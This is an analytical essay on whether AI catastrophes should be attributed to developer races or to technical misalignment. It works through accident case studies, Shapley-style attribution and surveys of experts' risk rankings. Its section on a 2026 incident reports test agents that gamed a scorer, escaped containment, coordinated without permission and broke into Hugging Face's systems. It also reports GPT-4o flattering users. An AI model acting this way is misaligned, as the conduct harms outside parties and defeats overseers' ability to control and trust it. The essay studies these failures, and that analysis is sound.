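If the last step is not automatically the cause, an opponent can object that there is nowhere to stop tracing causes back. The race explains why the managers skipped the method, but the race has causes too. Investors funded both companies because they expected the winner to take most of the market. They expected this partly because software had made earlier winners rich. None of this would have happened without the transistor. Someone who blames the race has to explain why we should trace the causes back to the race and stop there.

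We could end the search for a cause at the nearest voluntary human act, which here is the managers' decision. This would be convenient, but it would rule out structural explanations in advance, because every race works through somebody's decisions.

Courts also use scope of risk to limit how far back they trace a harm. The people who invented the transistor were not careless about misaligned AI, so courts would not trace the catastrophe to them. This is a good rule for deciding who should pay damages, but many explanations of a catastrophe involve no carelessness. For example, two careful governments might create a dangerous race because neither can verify what the other is doing.

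Lipton's likelihood test does not stop the search for earlier causes either. It excludes the earlier speeding but not the transistor, which made an AI catastrophe more likely because without it there might have been no powerful AI.

A fourth rule is to stop at whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Hitchcock and Knobe attribute this idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted to give such people a reason to prevent accidents, though they say their own criteria have nothing to do with economic cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a joint delay would have cost 5 billion dollars and a research programme to shorten the method would have cost 2 billion. Whoever could have funded the research then counts as the cause. If the research had cost 8 billion, the cause would instead be whoever could have arranged the delay. The rule is useful for setting incentives, but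 it does not describe what happened, since the catastrophe would have happened in the same way in both cases.

The most reasonable place to stop depends on why we are asking. If we want to prevent another catastrophe, we can keep going back as long as people could still change the next step and changing it would make a real difference to the risk. A negotiator would go past the managers to the rivalry, and perhaps to the belief that second place is worthless, but not to the transistor. An engineer could likewise trace the unintended goal to the way A trained the system and to the six months of work that A left out, but would have no reason to go back to the invention of machine learning.

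## How investigators have explained real failures

Accident investigators also have to decide how far back to trace a harm, and they usually publish their reasons. The four cases below involve a self-driving car, an airliner, a chatbot and a large group of AI agents under test. In each case, something technical went wrong, and the company had both rivals and some way of making the failure less likely. None was a catastrophe on the scale of the example case, and only the chatbot and the agents were misaligned. The cases are useful here because people have tried to find out why the companies did not use the remedies they had.

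### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software changed its classification of her several times, from vehicle to unknown object and later to bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account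 for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car had enough time to stop. With 3.9 seconds left before impact, it was about 243 feet away and travelling just under 45 miles per hour. Within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, it needed roughly 140 feet to stop. But the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car. On Christiano's definition, this was a mistake rather than misalignment, because the system failed to recognise a person and was not pursuing a goal Uber didn't want.

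Uber had several safeguards available. Volvo had built its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking into the car, but these were off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber also recorded its operators at work but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had used two operators in each car until less than five months before the crash, when it cut back to one, while Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

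Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this crash as their main example of an accident with structural causes. The NTSB's account of the braking does not support the popular explanation that Uber disabled the car's braking to look good beside its competitors. Uber's software could still brake hard if that would avoid a collision. But when it detected an emergency, it first waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If it could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber said it added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car take extreme action unnecessarily.

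Neither that explanation nor the board's list of findings mentions competitors. A car that keeps braking for nothing would also make a poor impression in a demonstration, so Uber could have had both motives, but it would take evidence from inside the company to show the second. The comparison with Cruise is slightly unfavourable to the competitive explanation, because Cruise was in the same market and kept its second operator. (It may have been under less pressure, of course.)

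### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB divides its explanation of an accident into a probable cause and contributing factors. In Tempe, it found the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone, on which she had been streaming a television show. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

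The findings do not support reading this as a ranking of causes by importance. The board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but it also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If such lapses are typical, a company that puts one person in a car for hours should expect them, and Uber's arrangements were as necessary to the crash as the operator's inattention.

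The NTSB named the operator, the person nearest to the harm, as the probable cause of the crash, but none of its six recommendations concerned her conduct. The board addressed them to the federal highway safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators, and Uber, trying to prevent another crash by changing the organisations around her.

An investigator using the same format for the example case might list A's decision to skip the method as the probable cause and the rivalry as a contributing factor. This would not imply that removing the rivalry would have helped less than changing A's decision.

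The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil damages suits. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. Prosecutors did charge the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The evidence of competitive pressure is much better for the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The technical fault lay in a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The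 program did what Boeing had designed it to do with the readings it received, so the fault was a dangerous design rather than an unintended goal.

The plane already had a second sensor of the same kind, and after the crashes Boeing changed MCAS to compare the two. Business Jet Traveler reported that congressional investigators had found "multiple missed opportunities" to make the design safer, along with faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond.

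The fullest official account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which has a section on competitive pressure. Boeing's European rival, Airbus, was selling a new aircraft, the A320neo. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the committee found that pressure to compete led to extensive efforts to cut costs, keep the programme on schedule and avoid slowing the production line. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports that senior managers had countdown clocks installed in conference rooms, which Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, took as a message to employees that meeting production deadlines mattered more than safety.

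The clocks are good evidence of hurry, but they don't explain why MCAS used one sensor. Pilot training links competition to MCAS more closely. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew older 737s to move to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if the MAX required them. Boeing therefore had a reason to treat MCAS as a minor change, and it left the program out of the pilots' manuals. Competition from Airbus plausibly strengthened that reason, because an airline that had to retrain its pilots anyway would find it easier to switch suppliers. A manufacturer without rivals might still have wanted to save its customers money, but it would have had less to lose by admitting that pilots needed more training.

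Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, quotes the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's conclusion that the crashes did not result from any "singular failure, technical mistake or mismanaged event". The committee summed up the causes in one sentence as faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That sentence doesn't mention Airbus, probably because the committee saw competition as a reason for Boeing's failures rather than as another failure. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so it was not a bipartisan finding, but anyone who worked in those conference rooms could confirm or deny that the clocks were there.

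Like the drug industry that Carlsmith discussed, aviation had a regulator, the FAA. But according to the committee, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf also failed to alert it to some safety problems. In the example case, a rule requiring A and B to spend six months on alignment would help only if the regulator could refuse them an exemption.

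The passengers and crews suffered most. Boeing lost billions of dollars, and airlines had to ground the aircraft. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution in a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. The department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge rejected a plea deal in 2024. In November 2025 the same judge dismissed the charge at the department's request, under a new agreement that required Boeing to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. The charge concerned deception, so a trial would not have had to decide whether competition with Airbus caused the crashes.

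### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI did not intend this, and its published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. The updated model was therefore misaligned in the sense used here, though far less dangerously than the system in the example case.

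OpenAI explained the technical fault in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains a model partly by scoring its responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a new source of scores, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

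OpenAI had some warning before launch, because a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none specifically reported sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Its standard tests and a small user trial both looked good. Managers had to decide whether the experts' impressions justified holding back the update, and they launched it because users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

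The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The remedies it then adopted required fairly few resources. They included tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for users willing to give feedback, and a rule that bad behaviour could block a launch even if the evidence was only qualitative.

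OpenAI's explanation mentions no rival or deadline. Managers let users' approval of the update outweigh the experts' doubts, and they may have done so because OpenAI competes for users. But a company with no competitors would also want to please its users, and a manager with plenty of time might have made the same decision after seeing the same favourable results. The five major updates OpenAI had released in the previous year show that it worked quickly, but not that it worked more quickly because of Google or Anthropic.

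A and B's managers knew they were skipping a method that mattered, whereas OpenAI's managers had only a vague warning that conflicted with most of their data, so OpenAI's decision was closer to an error of judgment than to a gamble. Users bore the immediate consequences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had to withdraw the update and explain itself in public. No outside body reported on the episode the way the NTSB reported on Tempe.

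### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case of misalignment among the four happened in July 2026, during internal OpenAI tests of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

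OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

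No human directed the attack, and many agents joined it even though their reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task. This awareness suggests misalignment rather than a mistake, as Shah and colleagues define those terms. Some agents refused to take part.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described four patterns of misalignment. The agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Training had encouraged some of this. In one case from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent obtained a program it was supposed to recreate without seeing, copied it, and was rewarded for doing so. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

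The two investigations differ over what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says a primary driver was the attempt to look up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the answers to their tasks but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI accepts that this belief led many agents to continue, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score by means OpenAI did not want them to use.

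OpenAI had safeguards that would have made the attack less likely. In later experiments, the instructions and controls that surround its public products cut the models' tendency to break into computer systems by a factor of more than 100. The company also found that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Neither safeguard was running during the tests. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections to measure what the models could do without them. That does not explain the lack of monitoring, because a system that only alerts staff would not have lowered the models' scores.

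Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
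| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed after security fixes |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it connected them to the attack |

The tests resumed two days after OpenAI had taken the compromised service offline. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, even though other staff had seen signs of it weeks earlier. Either poor communication inside the company or pressure to keep up with a rival would be enough to explain the quick restart. The published evidence supports the first explanation and doesn't cover the second.

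OpenAI therefore blames the models' aims, the containment and the organisation. CyberScoop described the company's conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. The outside researchers agree that alignment was part of the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports their view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. None of these sources shows that rivalry with other developers was a cause. The research model was not due for release, so the simplest competitive explanation, that OpenAI skipped a safeguard to launch a product first, does not fit.

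A broader explanation might include race dynamics. OpenAI says that it was developing many of the alignment methods it is now applying more widely well before the incident, and that its safety work since then has delayed frontier research at significant cost. So it faced something like an alignment cost and had methods it could perhaps have used sooner. If documents showed that it had put off this work to keep pace with Anthropic or Google, the case would look much more like that of A and B. OpenAI has not said why it did not apply the methods earlier.

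Hugging Face bore most of the immediate harm. The agents accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private collections of its code, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said its customers were unaffected. It locked away the research model and paused some of its training.

### Why the reports might have missed a race

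The outside researchers were unlikely to find evidence of a race at OpenAI because they were not asked to look for it. OpenAI confined their inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week of that period. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They spent six days on the premises and read agents' messages and reasoning, which could show why an agent joined the attack but not why a manager had restarted the tests. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

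Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail or give outsiders access. The NTSB, by contrast, has a legal mandate and can continue its inquiry even if a company objects. An AI company that invites investigators can decide which questions they will answer, and it would probably be least willing to include questions about its business strategy. The Decoder reported that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

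The importance of a report's silence therefore depends on who wrote it and what they could see. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance, before anyone investigates, that a race explains why a company left out a safeguard. Suppose also that a company in this position would admit it in its own report 20 percent of the time, and that a company with some other reason would wrongly blame a race 2 percent of the time. If the company's report does not mention rivals, the chance falls only from 25 to about 21 percent. If independent investigators could read every schedule and would find and report the race 80 percent of the time, with the same 2 percent rate of false alarms, their silence would lower the chance to about 6 percent. (These figures are invented.)

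### What would establish a race as a cause

To blame a race for a failure like these, an investigator has to show that the people in charge were under pressure from a rival, that they left out a safeguard because of that pressure, and that the safeguard would have prevented the harm or made it much less likely. The strength of the evidence on these points varies across the four cases.

| Case | Pressure from a rival | Safeguard left out because of it | Safeguard would have helped |
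|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Not in the NTSB's findings | Not shown | Very probably |
| Boeing | Well documented | Plausible, through pilot training | Very probably |
| GPT-4o | Not in OpenAI's account | Not shown | Probably |
| Hugging Face | Not in the published reports | Not shown | Very probably |

The evidence is strongest in the last column because engineers can often test a safeguard after the event. Uber ran its new software on the old crash, and OpenAI ran its monitors on records of the attack. Investigators can't rerun a management meeting, so the other columns depend on what people wrote at the time and what they say under questioning.

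Internal schedules are a good place to start. In the example case, suppose that A's January plan included six months of alignment work, B announced a release date in March, and A's April plan no longer included the work. The change would be hard to explain without B. Minutes in which A's managers weighed the six months against B's date would be stronger evidence, because they would record the reason for the change as well as its timing. Boeing's countdown clocks show that its managers cared about the schedule, but a document showing that they rejected a second sensor for MCAS because the redesign would let Airbus win orders would tie the schedule to the fault.

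The existence of a rival is weak evidence that competition caused a failure, because leading AI companies have rivals both when they apply their safeguards and when they don't. An investigator who starts with a 25 percent chance that a race was responsible should stay at 25 percent after learning that the company had a competitor. A schedule like A's is stronger evidence. If investigators would find one in 30 percent of the cases where a race was responsible and in only 3 percent of the others, finding one would raise the chance from 25 percent to about 77 percent.

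Investigators also have to separate rivalry from other reasons for haste. Shareholders may want lower costs even when a company dominates its market, and Dickens imagines a chief executive who hurries because he wants power. One way to tell these apart is to check whether the pressure changed when the rival's position did. If B dropped out in May and A still refused to restore the alignment work, the race would no longer be enough to explain A's hurry.

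Investigators have no equivalent of the invented table, which shows directly what the race added, but they could compare how often hurried and unhurried teams left out the same safeguard. The unhurried teams might be building weaker systems that need fewer precautions, though, or might attract more careful engineers. A fairer comparison would follow one company before and after a serious rival appeared, or two of its teams that used the same methods under different deadlines. Even then, the result would show only how much hurry raises the risk in general, and investigators would still need the schedules and minutes to show that hurry caused a particular omission.

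## How the label changes the ranking of risks

Anyone compiling a list of AI risks still has to decide where to put a catastrophe like this one, even with access to A's schedules and minutes. The choice matters because funders and governments use such lists to decide which risks deserve the most money and attention.

### Two rankings of the same risks

Suppose that, besides the 30 percent risk of a catastrophe from a misaligned system, the racing developers create a 10 percent risk that somebody misuses a working system to cause a catastrophe, and an 8 percent risk of some other structural catastrophe, such as a war after AI weakens nuclear deterrence. These figures are invented, like the others in the example. For simplicity, we assume that at most one of the three catastrophes happens, so the total risk is 48 percent.

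One analyst labels each catastrophe by its last step. Another counts a risk as structural if it would disappear once the developers became patient. Patience would remove 27 of the 30 points of misalignment risk, so the second analyst moves those 27 to the structural heading. (We assume for now that patience would not affect misuse.)

| Heading | Labelled by last step | Race-dependent risk counted as structural |
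|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 30 | 3 |
| Misuse | 10 | 10 |
| Structural | 8 | 35 |

Misalignment falls from first place in the first ranking to last in the second, and structural risk rises from last to first, even though the two analysts assign the same probability to every event and agree about what a delay would achieve. If a foundation divided $48 million in proportion to the points, alignment researchers would get $30 million under the first ranking and $3 million under the second.

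In the example, making alignment easy would lower the risk from misaligned systems to 2 percent even if the race continued, which would remove most of the risk that the second analyst calls structural. Someone who read only the second ranking might miss this and conclude that alignment research could remove at most 3 points of risk. David Johnston reasoned in a similar way in a comment on Krueger's post about accidents and misuse, where he wrote that a solution to the alignment problem seemed to address accident risk but not structural risk. An agreement between A and B would remove 27 of the points that the first ranking lists under misalignment, but someone who read only that ranking might think the agreement could affect only the 8 structural points.

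The second analyst's rule is also difficult to apply consistently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that racing makes misuse more likely, because powerful capabilities reach malicious people before developers have security measures ready. If 4 of the 10 points for misuse depend on the race, the analyst should move those to structural risk as well, which gives 39 points for structural risk, 6 for misuse and 3 for misalignment. The label "structural" would then mean little more than that slower development could have prevented the harm.

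### Why the shares add up to too much

The two reductions already worked out, 28 points for easy alignment and 27 for patience, add up to 55, so they can't be used to divide the 30 points between the two causes.

With patient developers and easy alignment, the risk is 1 percent. Racing alone raises it to 2 percent, and difficult alignment alone raises it to 3 percent. With both causes, the risk is 30 percent, whereas it would be 4 percent if their effects simply added up. The other 26 points are interaction, the part of a risk that appears only when two causes are present together.

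| Part of the 30 percent | Points |
|---|---|
| Present without either cause | 1 |
| Added by racing alone | 1 |
| Added by difficulty alone | 2 |
| Added only when both are present | 26 |

Of the 29 points above the baseline, 26 therefore depend on both causes. Removing either cause removes all 26, so adding the two reductions counts those points twice.

Risks may tend to multiply rather than add, but the causes interact on either assumption. Racing doubles the risk when alignment is easy, and difficulty triples it when developers are patient, so if risks multiply, we would expect a risk of 6 percent with both. The actual risk is five times that. Had it been exactly 6 percent, we would have found 2 points of interaction by adding the risks but none by multiplying them.

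### The Shapley division

There is a well-known way to make the shares add up. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. Each player receives the average of what they add, taken over every order in which the players could join. We can treat the two causes as players who "earn" the 29 points above the baseline:

1. If difficulty comes first, it adds 2 points (from 1 to 3), and racing then adds 27 (from 3 to 30).
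2. If racing comes first, it adds 1 point (from 1 to 2), and difficulty then adds 28 (from 2 to 30).
3. Difficulty's average is (2 + 28) / 2 = 15 points, and racing's is (27 + 1) / 2 = 14.

The shares now add up to 29. Each cause's share is what it adds alone plus half of the interaction. An equal split is reasonable for two people dividing a bill, since neither has a better claim to the shared part. It is less clear why half of the interaction should be attributed to the race, except as a convention.

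The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose racing raises the risk only because no regulator makes the developers wait, and we list the rivalry and the missing regulator separately. The three causes can then be added in six orders. Difficulty adds 28 points in the two orders where it comes last and only 2 in the other four, so its share is (2 × 28 + 4 × 2) / 6, or about 10.7 points. The rivalry and the missing regulator get about 9.2 each. Together, the social causes now have 18.3 points, up from 14 when racing was a single cause, and they rank above the technical one only because we split racing in two.

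The biologist Richard Lewontin and the philosopher Elliott Sober raised a more basic objection to dividing effects in this way. Lewontin, writing in 1974 about genes and environments, imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. Sober argued in 1988 that we can divide an effect among its causes only if each contributes independently of the others, as when two forces push on the same object.

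In the example, we can credit racing with 1 point and difficulty with 2, but the remaining 26 depend on both causes, as a wall depends on both bricks and mortar, and can't be divided between them. I think Lewontin and Sober's objection rules out treating the 15 and 14 as measurements of how much each cause contributed.

 The division is still usable as a convention for people who have to settle on some figure.

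Lewontin also warned that an analysis of this kind applies only to the range of conditions it covers. Racing adds 1 point of risk if alignment is easy and 27 if it is of intermediate difficulty, so the importance of racing depends on how difficult alignment is, which nobody knows.

### Problem profiles and competence profiles

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a way to reason about this uncertainty by separating the technical facts, which he calls the "problem profile", from people's capacity to deal with them. The problem profile includes which training methods produce scheming systems and how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI system's reasoning readable. People can discover these facts but not change them. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles under which our civilisation would avoid losing control of AI, whether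 or not it also gained the main benefits of superintelligence.

The overall risk combines the two. For each possible problem profile, we multiply the probability that we face it by the probability that we would fail on it, and then add up the results:

risk = sum over profiles of P(profile) × P(failure, given that profile)

Carlsmith thinks competence depends mainly on three "security factors": progress in making systems safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back development when it is dangerous. He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave whose walls are partly covered in toxic slime. Explorers need a heat-lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and the patience to melt it before walking on. A and B have the lamp and can see the slime, but each keeps walking because the other does.

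In this scheme, a race acts mainly through restraint and is not a separate factor. Each developer may take more risk for fear that another will gain power or market share. Carlsmith's simplified model compares the most capable system a developer has built with the most capable one it could build safely. A and B fit this model slightly awkwardly because they could build their systems safely but choose not to. Carlsmith lists this possibility in a footnote among the complications he leaves out.

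We can use his formula to calculate how much of the risk depends on racing. The invented table needs a third level of difficulty, at which six months of work usually fails to align a system.

| Invented probability of catastrophe | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers racing | 2% | 30% | 90% |
| Developers patient | 1% | 3% | 80% |

Suppose we think there is a 40 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 40 percent chance that it is intermediate and a 20 percent chance that it is hard. The risk with racing developers is then

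0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 30.8%

With patient developers, the risk is 17.6 percent instead of 30.8 percent. The difference of 13.2 points is 43 percent of the higher figure. This share is very different under other beliefs about difficulty.

| Chance of easy / intermediate / hard | Risk if racing | Risk if patient | Difference | Share that depends on racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 13.4% | 5.45% | 7.95 points | 59% |
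| 40 / 40 / 20 | 30.8% | 17.6% | 13.2 points | 43% |
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 69.2% | 56.7% | 12.5 points | 18% |

Two people could therefore agree completely about how racing affects risk at each level of technical difficulty and still disagree about whether AI risk comes mostly from racing, because they disagree about how hard the technical problem is.

The share of risk attributed to racing is also a poor guide for a funder deciding how much patience is worth. The optimist in the top row attributes 59 percent of the risk to racing and the pessimist in the bottom row only 18 percent, but the pessimist expects patience to reduce the risk by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 7.95 for the optimist.

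Most of the benefit of patience comes from the intermediate case, which accounts for 10.8 of the 13.2 points under the 40/40/20 weights. The hard case adds 2 and the easy case 0.4. That is why A and B are worth studying even if intermediate difficulty is no more likely than the alternatives.

### Where existing lists put a race

Published lists of AI risks differ partly because their writers had different purposes. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need, and their plan for Google DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment. They would plan for the escaped system under misalignment, where they see the AI as the adversary. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own approach, often including new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

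Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope, but they do not rank them low. They call them "a much bigger category" and say that shared standards are especially important to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They also leave out mistakes, but they do so because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. The list of what the company is working on does not show that the reasons differ.

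*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each risk gets exactly one value for each of these, with "Other" for cases that are ambiguous or that arise from people and AI systems together.

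The example case is hard to code in this way. The cause could be the managers who skipped the method, the system that escaped, or both. The system was aiming at the outcome, but the managers did not want it. The managers skipped the method before deployment, but the damage came after. A coder could defend several combinations, and each would put the same catastrophe in a different part of the database.

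Slattery and colleagues labeled 21 percent of the coded risks "Other" because the cause was ambiguous or involved an interaction, and they found that existing taxonomies rarely explained such interactions. The number of entries under a heading is a poor measure of danger. Only 7 percent of the documents covered risks from several AI systems acting together, perhaps because writers have neglected these risks rather than because they are unlikely.

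The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, so the example case would count as a malfunction. This is close to labelling by the last step, and it would produce a ranking similar to the first analyst's.

Other writers treat racing as something that makes the main risks worse, rather than as a main risk itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of the literature, has three main categories (misuse, misalignment and systemic risk) and five "risk amplifiers": race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. It argues that racing affects all three categories. In finance, for example, firms adopted algorithmic trading for its speed before markets had adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to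 flash crashes.

A and B would come under misalignment, with race dynamics as an amplifier. They also fit two of the other amplifiers. Their managers knowingly accept a danger to protect their market position, which the survey calls indifference, and the two companies face a collective action problem. Giving each amplifier its own share of the risk would count the same decision three times.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls something a risk factor if it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being the catastrophe's direct mechanism. His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if such a war were certain not to happen. He put the total risk at about one in six, so by his estimates great-power war accounted for more than one percentage point, more than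 most of the individual risks he examined.

Ord's method can measure how much racing contributes to risk without reducing the total for misalignment. Suppose racing is responsible for 27 of the 30 points under misalignment, 4 of the 10 under misuse and 5 of the 8 under other structural harms. Racing then accounts for 36 points as a risk factor, and misalignment still accounts for 30. Because the two figures overlap, they belong in separate lists, one of catastrophes and one of factors that make them more likely.

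*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each risk on seven dimensions, including whether it comes from competence or failure and whether it involves one agent or several. The escaped system could count as both a danger from a competent AI system and a product of several developers' interactions. This preserves more information than a single heading does. It doesn't rank the risks, but that may be better than ranking them misleadingly.

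### What surveys of experts measure

Surveys that ask experts which dangers worry them most have the same problem, because respondents can only rate the scenarios on the questionnaire, which its designers have already labeled.

In a large survey from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The full survey had 2,778 respondents. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was highest for these five:

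| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The list also included two items about AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system whose goals were "not set right" caused a catastrophe. In the other, such systems became very powerful and reduced people's role in decisions. A respondent who feared a takeover by a misaligned system could express that fear under both. No item covered a race between developers, so someone who thought a takeover likely only because of racing could not give that reason.

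The respondents rated their concern about each scenario, not its probability, and they could give every scenario the highest rating, so the percentages are not shares of a total. A scenario such as false information may also rank highly because it is already happening, even if respondents think a takeover would be far worse.

The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on ratings from 272 experts, does treat competitive dynamics as a separate risk. This lets experts express concern about racing, but it makes double counting easier. Someone who believes that a race will lead a developer to release a misaligned system has reason to give high ratings to both competition and AI systems that pursue their own goals. If many experts do this, both risks will rank highly because of one expected catastrophe, and adding them together would count that catastrophe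 twice.

Survey designers could reduce the problem by asking experts how likely a takeover is if leading developers race, and how likely it is if those developers agree to wait for one another. The difference between the two answers would show how much each expert thinks racing matters, and nobody would have to decide whether to call the takeover structural.

### Is most AI risk structural?

Krueger makes the boldest claim of this kind, that most existential risk from AI is structural. He added that a risk can be structural and still be caused by out-of-control AI. Even the doom stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning about misaligned superintelligence, seemed to Krueger full of race dynamics and teams finding excuses to cut corners.

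The claim is very plausible if it means only that incentives play some part in most of the ways AI could destroy humanity. Almost all of these scenarios require somebody to build or release a dangerous system, which people usually do for a reward. But most also require a system that is hard to align, so in this sense most of the risk is technical too.

The claim is more interesting if it means that better incentives would remove most of the risk. With the invented figures, patience removes 59 percent of the risk under the optimistic view of alignment, 43 percent under the middle weights and 18 percent under the pessimistic view. By that measure, Krueger is right only if alignment is probably not very hard.

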